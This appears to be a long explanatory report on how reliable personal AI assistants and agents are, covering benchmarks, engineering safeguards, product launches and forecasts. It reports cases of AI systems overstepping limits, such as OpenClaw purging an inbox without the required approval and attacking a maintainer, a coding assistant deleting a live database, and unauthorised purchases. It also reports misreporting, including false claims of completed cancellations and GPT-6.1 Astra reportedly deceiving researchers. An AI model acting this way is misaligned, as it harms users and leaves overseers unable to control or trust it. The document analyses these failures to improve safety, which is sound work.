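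Assistant makers answer that they can make successful attacks rare and limit the damage each one does. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access, so engineers have to cap it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) also treats the problem as one of software engineering. It calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, independent action, added extensions and privileged access in one loop, and it proposes safer ways to build them.

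The makers' case depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose the model stops 97.13% of attacks, a filter stops 90% of those that remain, and a check on outgoing actions stops 90% of the rest. About one attack in 3,500 would then succeed. But if messages that fool the model are also more likely to get past the other two layers, and each layer stops only half of them, about one attack in 140 would succeed. Two models trained on similar text may well share a weakness that a fixed spending limit or list of permitted recipients would not have.

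Better integration can therefore reduce the harm from a weakness in the model, but the most dependable layers of protection also restrict the assistant most. Such restrictions are easy to accept for payments, where a $50 limit is a minor inconvenience. They are harder to accept for the mailbox, which has to accept messages from strangers and also receives the password-reset links for most of the user's other accounts.

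## How often an assistant finishes a task correctly

An assistant can also get a job wrong when nobody is attacking it. It may pick the wrong date, skip a page or stop before the last step. Longer jobs give it more chances to make mistakes. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step job succeeds only 67% of the time (0.98^20). To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, the assistant would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

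Even a 99% success rate is not very good for an assistant in daily use. At ten tasks a day, the assistant would fail about once every ten days, and only about one month in 20 would pass without a failure.

The formula treats every mistake as fatal, which is too harsh. An assistant that opens the wrong page can notice and go back.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep the one that works. It is the wrong measure for a task like paying the rent, which has to succeed every month. In 2024 Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Their test, τ-bench, has an agent handle refunds, bookings and cancellations for simulated customers.

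| Success rate per attempt | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.0% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95.1% |

The table applies to an agent with the same chance of success on every task. An agent that averages 80% might instead always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest. Its pass^5 would then be 80% rather than 33%, and its user could learn which tasks not to give it.

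In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent agents are by running each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on the same tasks. They used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

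Each task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Average consistency across the tasks was modest for every model, and the newest did not reliably improve on both tests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do the same job.

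The researchers also made tools fail at random and reworded the requests. Most models handled the tool failures well. Rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", caused more trouble, though some models were far more sensitive to it than others.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score may understate the progress a user would notice, because it also rewards an agent for taking the same actions in the same order and at the same cost each time. Someone waiting for a refund hardly cares whether the assistant read the store's policy before or after it found the receipt. The score for coping with broken tools also had little room to rise, since it was near its maximum for most models. Even so, results were still modest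 on the narrower measure of whether the agent gets the same task right every time.

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation for all of them was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

### A computer with every account already open

τ-bench tests an agent that works for a company. In June 2026, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, tested agents that work for one person. They built a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the television comedy *The Office*, with 17 web apps that imitate services such as Gmail, WhatsApp, Airbnb and Chase bank. Scott's records agree with one another. A trip to Philadelphia, for example, appears as a room booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and several emails.

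The tasks come from real requests. The researchers read 2,749 anonymised examples from an online community of OpenClaw users, dropped duplicates and anything a simulated computer could not do, and rewrote the rest to fit Scott's data. That left 184 tasks of six types. The table gives the average partial credit for two of the models on each type.

| Type | Tasks | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
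|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | 64 | Send Pam $100, after checking that she is a contact | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Job across several apps | 48 | Recruit people for a fan club, email them and schedule a party | 76.6% | 32.5% |
| Comparison of sources | 25 | Work out whether Scott can afford two trips he has booked | 76.1% | 57.7% |
| Totals and reports | 23 | Rank the people Scott sent money to in the last two months | 81.9% | 34.5% |
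| Looking up a fact | 13 | Find Scott's loyalty tier with an airline | 83.8% | 61.2% |
| Finding a habit | 11 | Work out what Scott usually tips on deliveries | 94.7% | 59.1% |

Each model worked from screenshots and could click, type and use a command line, with up to 100 turns per task. Each task has 3 to 13 criteria, with an average of 6.5, and another model used the screenshots and the record of actions to judge each criterion separately. A task counts as fully solved only if the model meets every criterion. The rubric score gives partial credit and weights some criteria more heavily.

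| Model | Fully solved | Rubric score | Fully solved, seven or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% | 0% |

Opus fully solved 66% of the tasks that used one app and 36% of those that used seven or more, though the second figure is only eight of 22 tasks. It took 46.5 steps per task on average. If every mistake had made the task fail, a success rate of 55.4% over that many steps would mean getting about 98.7% of the steps right.

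Scott's apps were all signed in before the test began, and no model had to find a password, wait for an approval or get past a shop's block on outside assistants. Lack of access therefore does not explain these failures, which is evidence against the view that models are already good enough and only need access. The interface may still have contributed to the failures, since models in the iOSWorld experiment did much worse when they worked from the screen alone.

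The software around the model also affected its score. In a preliminary run, giving GPT-5.5 a command line lowered its rubric score by about 24 points, because the model tended to look up an answer and stop without doing the work. After the researchers added a short instruction to carry out the work in the visible apps, the command line instead raised the score by 3.6 points.

### How the models failed

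Jang and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations of failed criteria into five types.

| Failure | Count |
|---|---|
| The model stopped before it had finished | 354 |
| It never opened one of the apps it needed | 323 |
| It gave up after an error, a pop-up or a slow page | 129 |
| It started a document but did not save or export it | 47 |
| It made up a fact about Scott | 31 |

In one run, GPT-5.5 visited nine apps but never opened the one where it was supposed to make a restaurant reservation. The two GPT models accounted for 235 of the 354 early stops. Every model had instructions not to stop until it had produced and verified what the user wanted, so telling a model to check its work is not enough.

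The two Claude models in particular tended to read an app's data through the command line and skip the visible action. On a task about three projects, one of them used 55 rounds of commands and never opened the projects on screen. The grading is debatable. The model failed if the user wanted the projects changed, but if the user only wanted an answer, how the model got it should not matter. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of grading can penalise a correct answer.

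The counts are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common each one is, because they add up to 884, while the rubric scores imply roughly 3,600 failed criteria across the six models. The test also has only one fictional user, one AI judge and one run per task. With 184 tasks, chance alone could move Opus's 55.4% by about seven points either way.

### Partial credit and finished jobs

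Opus earned 81.8% of the available credit but finished only 55.4% of the tasks. A company could truthfully advertise either figure, but the higher one includes credit for partly finished tasks. If a user asks for a flight, a hotel and a calendar entry, an assistant that delivers everything except the hotel earns two-thirds of the credit without finishing the task.

Opus's errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks. If each criterion had an independent 81.8% chance of passing, a task with 6.5 criteria would pass all of them about 27% of the time (0.818^6.5), but Opus fully solved about twice that share. In the tasks it did not fully solve, it earned 59% of the credit on average, which suggests that it usually missed more than one criterion.

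The comparison is rough because the rubric score is weighted, so 81.8% is not exactly the share of criteria that passed. The number of criteria also varies, and tasks with only three are much easier to complete by luck. This variation cannot explain the whole difference, because even the most favourable mix of three-criterion and 13-criterion tasks with the same average number of criteria would give a completion rate of only about 38%.

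Criteria within a task also depend on one another. A model that never opens the restaurant app fails every criterion about the reservation, so one mistake can produce three failed criteria.

Errors concentrated in difficult jobs are better for users than scattered ones, if the difficult jobs are easy to recognise. The number of apps a job involves is one sign of difficulty. But Opus failed a third of the one-app tasks, so users would need to check its work even on jobs that look simple.

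### How newer models score

Results for the same model can vary considerably between reports. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from 15 July, lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1% instead of the original 29.3%, without explaining the change. *Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.3% for the same model with twice as many turns and no command line. Small differences between models therefore mean little. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites research that reached a similar conclusion about agent tests in general, because single-run results vary too much.

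Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the July leaderboard, 62.0% with the longer limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.4% with the original limit. Newer models have since replaced both, and other tests give some idea of how well the newer ones do.

Several models have scored above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop tasks. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, uses much longer tasks. Bai and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.3% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

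| Test | Model | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks only | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam V1.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 47.5% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam V1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 46.9% | not given |

The Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra figures come from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, which warns that Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run. The last two rows come from Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* and concern long professional jobs. The models are clearly getting better and faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75. But in tests of long jobs, the reported rates of full completion are still below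 half.

Most of these jobs are harder than moving a dentist's appointment, so a personal assistant should do better on ordinary errands. Real work can also be harder than a test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November trial of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, in which none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Tests also tend to state the task precisely, whereas people often don't. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took 74 tasks from existing tests and had a model rewrite each one as four different people might ask for it, for example a retired person with little technical knowledge or a manager with a deadline. A simulated user would answer any questions the assistant asked. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% with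 the original wording to 44% with the rewritten wording.

Part of that fall comes from how the tasks were graded. In one case, a user asked the assistant to confirm a fixed price before sending an offer. The assistant stopped before sending it, and the user gave it top marks, but the checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the assistant had stopped because the user asked it to. In 59.9% of them, it acted on the user's request but got it wrong.

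Asking more questions did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the assistants' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss, nor was showing it the user's profile in a separate test.

### Making a single action dependable

Engineers can make an action more dependable without changing the model. In the television refund, the riskiest moment is when the assistant files the claim. Careful software might handle it like this:

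1. It looks in the store's records for an existing claim on the order.
2. It writes the planned claim in a log, with a unique label, before sending anything.
3. It sends the claim to the store with the label attached.
4. If the connection drops before the store replies, it sends the same claim again with the same label. A store that supports such labels, which programmers call idempotency keys, recognises the repeat and returns the first result instead of opening a second claim.
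5. It looks the claim up in the store's records, and compares the order number, the amount and the payment method with what the user approved.
6. It records the result and sets a date to check the bank account.

The label is necessary because when no reply arrives, the claim may never have reached the store, or the store may have accepted it and the reply got lost. Suppose one action in 100 goes through but its reply gets lost. An assistant that takes ten actions a day and retries without the label would then duplicate an action about once every ten days. A duplicate calendar entry is a nuisance, but a duplicate bank transfer could leave the user unable to pay the rent.

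Email and ordinary web forms usually have no such label, so the assistant has to check whether the first attempt worked before it tries again, for example by looking in the sent-mail folder or the store's list of orders. If it can't tell, it should ask the user rather than guess.

Looking up the result in the service is more reliable than trusting a "thank you" page. The assistant can catch a form that the store never received, or a claim with the wrong amount. This check is less useful against misunderstandings. If the assistant enters a dentist's appointment for the wrong week, it has to compare the calendar with the dentist's email to catch the mistake.

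Even imperfect checks can make the same model much more likely to finish a job correctly. A job of 20 steps, each 98% reliable, succeeds 67% of the time without checks. If a check after each step catches 90% of the mistakes, and a second attempt always corrects them, each step becomes 99.8% reliable and the job succeeds 96% of the time. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the job succeeds 82% of the time.

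How much damage the remaining mistakes do depends on whether anyone can reverse them.

| Action | Can the assistant reverse it? | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar event | Yes, though guests may have seen the invitation | Invite guests last |
| Delete a file | Usually, until the service empties its bin | Keep a copy |
| Order a product | Often, by cancelling or returning it | Record the deadline for cancelling |
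| Send a bank transfer | Often only with the recipient's help | Require approval and set a limit |
| Send an email | No, once it has reached the recipient | Hold it for a few minutes first |
| Tell a stranger the user's address | No | Ask first |

The log should record what happened and how to reverse each action. Ordinary software should write it, because a log written by the model may be wrong.

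When a job needs several actions, the order matters too. An assistant rearranging a trip should reserve a hotel with free cancellation before it buys a nonrefundable flight. If the flight has sold out, it can cancel the hotel. If it buys the flight first, the user could be left with a flight and no room.

An average success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, and that tests of systems that act should also measure how well they recover. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases from 2025, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, bought something without the required confirmation. In both cases, it would be safer to have limits that the model cannot override, such as database permissions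 that block deletions or a card that requires the user's approval for each purchase.

Another way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to withhold the tools that could cause them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), when dots do background research that nobody requested, they have only read-only tools and cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action that follows from the research goes through separate checks.

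### False reports of completion

If an assistant fails at one job in 100 and reports which one, the user has one problem to fix. If it instead reports that all 100 succeeded, the user has to check every job or discover the failure later, perhaps after a store's deadline for claims has passed.

False reports are common in some tests. In Liu's cancellation scenarios, for example, assistants often told the user they had cancelled a service when they had not. Many such reports may be honest mistakes, made because the model misread a page or lost track of the task. Training could also encourage false reports if it rewards a convincing report without checking the result.

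An assistant would be more useful if it could indicate which tasks it was unsure about. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But a model that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help the user find the failures. To do that, it has to report higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent were worse than their predecessors.

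In September 2026, the day before it announced dots, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model reported its own actions inaccurately. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within the scope of its task, acting only with authorisation, and reporting openly what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and that OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help.

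Those two facts may be connected. According to TechSpot, Jain said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Persistence is useful when a page fails to load and the assistant tries again, but dangerous when a user or a website has refused permission and the assistant looks for a way round.

A test that counts only finished tasks could reward a model that also takes unwanted actions. MyPCBench, for instance, instructed its judge to consider one criterion at a time and ignore everything else, so a model could meet every criterion, send an unwanted email, and still get full marks. OpenAI tests for such actions separately. It launched dots on the existing GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data.

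A log written by ordinary software gives some protection against false reports, whether the model is mistaken or deceptive. Before the user sees "your refund request is in", the software can check the log for a matching claim number from the store and hold back the message if there is none. It can also list actions that the report left out. These checks work well for tool calls, which have a fixed format. When the assistant works through a browser, the log may contain only clicks and screenshots, and another model would have to work out what the assistant did.

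## What the assistants already launched have shown

Apple and Amazon both took years to replace their old assistants with more capable ones, even though they started with advantages that most assistant makers lack. Apple controls the iPhone, including its mail and calendar apps, and Amazon had already put Alexa speakers in millions of homes. Neither had to ask another company for access to its own devices.

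### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would use information from the user's messages, email and screen, and take actions inside apps. In Apple's demonstration, an employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and checked its current status. Apple then used the promised features to advertise the iPhone 16.

In March 2025 Apple postponed its new Siri features, saying they would take longer than it had thought. Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, a senior director on the Siri team, had told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Even at 80%, someone who made five requests a day would see about one of them fail.

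Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in interviews that June. He said Apple had a working version, but it was not reliable enough when people made less predictable requests, so the company had moved to a second design. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable foundation.

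Shortly before Meta launched Muse, Siegler wrote in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?* that Apple was about to release Siri AI "for real this time". Apps that use it cannot reach the App Store until spring 2027, almost three years after the original announcement.

Apple already controlled the phone's mail, calendar and screen, so a lack of access to them does not explain the delay. The actual cause is harder to identify. Federighi blamed the software's design, but Apple then changed the model as well as the design, so any improvement in Siri AI could come from either.

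### Amazon's rebuilt Alexa

Amazon first demonstrated an Alexa based on a modern language model in September 2023. In January 2025 Rohit Prasad, who led the company's work on advanced AI, told the Financial Times that Amazon still had to fix the new Alexa's invented answers, slow responses and poor reliability. Prasad said the rate of invented answers had to be "close to zero". If people made 100 million requests a day, even one invented answer in a thousand would mean 100,000 false answers daily.

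Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and began gradually giving people access the next month. It costs $19.99 a month but is free for Amazon Prime members. Amazon said more than a million people had access by June 2025, and it opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US in February 2026.

Daniel Rausch, the Amazon executive in charge of Alexa, explained the engineering in more detail to The New York Times in 2025. The old Alexa followed fixed rules, so the same command produced the same action. A language model's output varies, which helps in conversation but is a problem when somebody wants the lights off. Amazon combined more than 70 models, including some from other companies, behind a single assistant, with software that sent each request to a suitable model.

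New York Times columnist Kevin Roose found Alexa+ more pleasant to talk to than the old Alexa and better at requests with several parts. But it was less reliable at some basic tasks, and it ignored a request to cancel an alarm.

Amazon had connected Alexa to alarms, lights and music services years earlier, so a missing connection did not cause the alarm failure. The new model had to learn to use the old connections as reliably as the fixed rules had. Of the problems Prasad named, invented answers come mainly from the model, while speed and reliability also depend on the software around it.

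### OpenClaw on people's own machines

In November 2025, while the large companies were working on their assistants, the programmer Peter Steinberger released an open-source one that anyone could run at home. He named it Clawdbot, then changed the name in January 2026 after Anthropic objected that it was too close to Claude. The program is now called OpenClaw. By early February, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub.

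OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and calls whichever model the user chooses. People send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A timer wakes it regularly to check for tasks, and users can add abilities by installing small packages called skills. Siegler notes that Apple's Mac mini may have sold out because people wanted machines to run it.

People used OpenClaw for household jobs as well as office work. MK describes Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru who kept throwing out food he had forgotten about. He is building a module that scans groceries by barcode and reminds him to use them before they expire. Another module summarises the previous day's important emails, and a third turns on his PC and vacuums particular rooms. Users of Hermes Agent, a similar open-source program from Nous Research, had collected 276 use cases by May 2026. One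 was a trading program that reportedly turned $100 into $216 in 48 hours, though users who lost money had less reason to add their results to the list.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation that keeps it open source.

### How OpenClaw failed

The best-known failure happened to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 Yue posted on X that OpenClaw had started clearing out her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

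Later reports often said that OpenClaw had deleted her email. In the screenshots Yue posted, OpenClaw said in its apology that it had moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive, so she may have been able to recover them.

Yue said she had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to delete or archive and to wait for her approval, and that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She thought it failed on her real inbox because the inbox was so large that the software summarised the earlier conversation, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

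If Yue's explanation is right, fairly simple engineering could have prevented the problem. The software could have stored the approval rule outside the conversation and checked it before every deletion, or used a read-only mail token. A stop command from the phone could also have halted the program directly instead of going to the model as another message. A better model might have noticed that a mass deletion needed approval even without the instruction, but users shouldn't have to depend on that.

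Bloomberg reported that OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages after Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave it access to his iMessage account. It bombarded Boyd and his wife and also wrote to other contacts. A limit of, say, ten messages an hour would have contained the damage, whatever the cause.

Some failures came from outside the assistant. In February 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 were malicious, many of which tricked users into installing software that stole passwords. Better screening of the marketplace would help prevent such thefts, in which the model might play no part.

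In another case that month, an OpenClaw agent offered some code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the project, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's anonymous operator later said they had not told it to do so. The agent's connections worked and it had permission to publish posts, but it lacked the judgement not to publish this one.

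These users had installed experimental software and given it broad access, so their experience may be weak evidence about commercial products with stronger defaults. Siegler doubted that OpenClaw itself would reach a mass market, writing that people fall in love with movements "but end up marrying great products".

### The always-on assistants of 2026

The large companies then released their own versions. Unlike OpenClaw, most run on the company's computers, so the user does not have to keep a machine running at home.

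| Assistant | Release | Access and price |
|---|---|---|
| Google CC | December 2025, as a test | Adults in the US and Canada, with paying subscribers first |
| Google Gemini Spark | 2026, in phases | Also available through Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, since August |
| Meta Muse | September 2026 | Free, with charges for more usage or more advanced models |
| OpenAI dots | 29 September 2026 | Pro subscribers first; the $20-a-month Plus plan since 2 December |
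| Anthropic Claude Duet | October 2026 | Preview |

*Gemini Live Can Now Manage Gmail Inboxes and Use Google's Spark Agent* (Giret, 2026) reported that people could manage their Gmail inbox by voice and assign tasks to Spark in the same conversation. Gemini Live could also use information from YouTube and Google Photos.

Muse has the largest published user numbers. Meta's October figures imply at least 2.5 million daily users, which is a lot for a product about a month old. But a person who only reads a morning summary counts the same as one who lets Muse book a holiday, so the figure does not measure how much work people trusted it with or how often it got that work right.

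OpenAI introduced dots more cautiously. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that dots were first available to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, and that Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots towards subscribers' usage allowances. In late October it began letting some US users text their dots through the messaging company Linq.

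At the launch, Sam Altman described a dot as "an AI helper that always has your back", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reported that dots had problems during the live demonstration on stage.

On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the European countries it had left out. Plus costs $20 a month, a fifth of the price of the cheapest Pro plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). OpenAI attributed the wider release to improved efficiency, according to Forlini.

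### What reviewers found

Early reviewers mostly liked Muse. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff wrote that he was somewhat nervous when he gave it access to his inbox. It found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it. Ulanoff thought Muse's defining feature was that it looked for ways to help without being asked.

Radochia, who had been slow to warm to AI, was surprised to find Muse "actually pretty good" (*I tried Meta Muse for a week*, 2026). Radochia found it easy to start using because it didn't present a blank page or require learning how to write prompts, and recommended it as the first stop for people new to AI. Tom's Guide's *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* also praised how well Muse handled the work.

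Bell (2026) was warier in *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, placing Muse at the forefront of a "more immersive and intrusive" kind of AI. By then, Muse had also given Matt Robb's address to a stranger, and Amazon had blocked Muse from its store.

The most detailed account of dots comes from John Voorhees, who tried one for several days after the launch. In *OpenAI's Dots* (2026), he counts the permission requests among the dot's strengths. The dot started with little access and asked for more as tasks required it, and he found the requests natural rather than annoying. That is encouraging, but he used it for only a few days, and people tend to read prompts less carefully as they see more of them.

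Voorhees also found several limitations:

- **One Mac at a time.** To switch a dot to another Mac, Voorhees had to authorise it from that machine, which is difficult when travelling with a poor internet connection. The ChatGPT app also had to be open on that Mac.
- **One dot per person.** Work and personal tasks ended up in the same long conversation. Voorhees got round this by moving larger projects into separate threads in Codex, which worked reliably.
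- **No search.** Search did not cover the conversation with the dot, so finding an earlier result meant scrolling back through it.
- **Bugs in Spaces.** This is the part of ChatGPT where Voorhees stored documents that the dot had written.

OpenAI told Voorhees that it planned to allow several dots per person. Voorhees got the impression that OpenAI was holding back mainly to avoid running out of server capacity.

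All four are problems with the product around the model, and OpenAI could fix them without a better model. That fits the view that integration is the hard part. But reviews may miss the model's own mistakes. A reviewer notices a missing search box on the first day, but has to check the assistant's work against a store's policy to notice that it misread the policy.

OpenAI also says that a dot will catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, watch several websites for suitable apartments, and rearrange volunteers' shifts when an event has a scheduling conflict. These reviews did not test such jobs. They can run for weeks and depend on other people's replies, so a few days with a dot would not show how well it does them.

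### How much these cases reveal about causes

Ten tasks are too few to measure reliability. Even if Muse had completed all ten Tom's Guide tasks perfectly, its true failure rate on similar tasks could be as high as about 26%, since an assistant that fails that often has a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.74^10). A reviewer would need about 100 tasks without a failure to bring that upper limit down to 3%. Reviewers also choose the tasks themselves and may choose ones they expect to work.

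Bad experiences are just as hard to interpret, because the ones that spread widely are unusual. If one in every 100,000 daily users of Muse had a serious problem on any given day, that would be at least 25 problems a day, or about 750 a month. The few that reached the newspapers are consistent with that rate, but also with one ten times higher or lower.

Some failures are also hidden from the user, such as the leaks in the PrivacyFlow tests, so someone who is pleased with an assistant after a week may have missed them.

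Outsiders also rarely see enough to identify the cause. A pause on stage could come from an overloaded server, a slow connection or a model that chose the wrong next step, and the audience couldn't tell which. Yue's case is more informative because she posted her instructions and the program's replies. Even so, that the summary dropped the instruction is her own diagnosis, made soon after the event.

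The Apple and Amazon cases are firmer evidence that access to a person's accounts is not enough. Both companies owned the devices and many of the connections, yet both named reliability as a reason their assistants were late. But reliability depends on both the model and the software around it, and both companies were changing the two together.

Siegler also points out that people may not want an assistant to do some of the jobs that companies like to demonstrate. Companies often show an assistant booking a trip, but Siegler calls travel booking "a minefield of options and edge cases" and asks how many trips an average person books in a year. If a user delegates a task only twice a year, neither the user nor a reviewer will soon find out how often the assistant gets it wrong.

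The makers could provide much better evidence. When OpenAI or Meta puts a new model into an assistant, it could give the model to half of the users without changing the connections or permissions, then compare how many tasks each group has to correct, undo or repeat. It could also keep the model the same and improve one connector for half of the users. Companies routinely run such comparisons on their products, so they may already have the results.

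## The forecasts, and the argument that integration is the hard part

Well before dots and Muse went on sale, people had started predicting when capable personal assistants would arrive. Some of the predicted dates have passed. Others are in 2028 or later, so those forecasts can only be judged provisionally.

### Bill Gates on agents within five years

On 9 November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote on his blog that "software is still pretty dumb" and that this would change completely within five years (Fortune, 2023). "You won’t have to use different apps for different tasks," he wrote in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He predicted that anyone online would be able to have an AI assistant far beyond the technology of the time.

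Three years into its five-year period, the forecast is on track for availability. Muse is free, and OpenAI sells dots worldwide for $20 a month, although many people online can't afford that. The part about apps is further behind, since a Muse user who wants something from Amazon still has to open Amazon.

Gates did not forecast how often the assistant would get things right, so his prediction could come true on time even if the assistant fails at one errand in ten. He did anticipate several of the disputes. In *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy*, Belshaw quotes him asking who owns the data people share with an agent, whether the police could use an agent as evidence against its user, and who picks the agent's values.

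### Leopold Aschenbrenner on integration falling behind

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). He argued from trend lines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people, was plausible by 2027 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The abstract of a talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), gives the arithmetic. Computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together make a tenfold gain every year. "Unhobbling", such as giving a chatbot the use of a computer, would add to that.

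In the essay, Aschenbrenner also expected companies to need a great deal of tedious work to fit the next few generations of models into their systems. He expected a later model that could work like a remote colleague to need much less. Companies might therefore still be doing this work when a model arrived that made most of it unnecessary.

The first half of that has held up well. Developers in 2026 were still struggling with tokens and sign-in standards while models improved several times over. The second half is still open. None of the six models in Epoch AI's November trial met the standard for an employee, so the remote colleague is not here yet, and the date for AGI is still a year away. In the middle of the year, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two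 as open and two as too early to grade.

### OpenAI and AI 2027 on the agents of 2025

At the start of 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. A year later, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport wrote that both forecasts had failed.

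*AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, was more sceptical. It is best known for imagining superintelligence within a few years, but it describes the agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". In the scenario, companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but few people use them.

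In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project forecasters graded their own predictions and judged this passage correct. They cited ChatGPT agent, which was released in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia but struggled to find widespread use. They thought coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than they had expected. Progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast.

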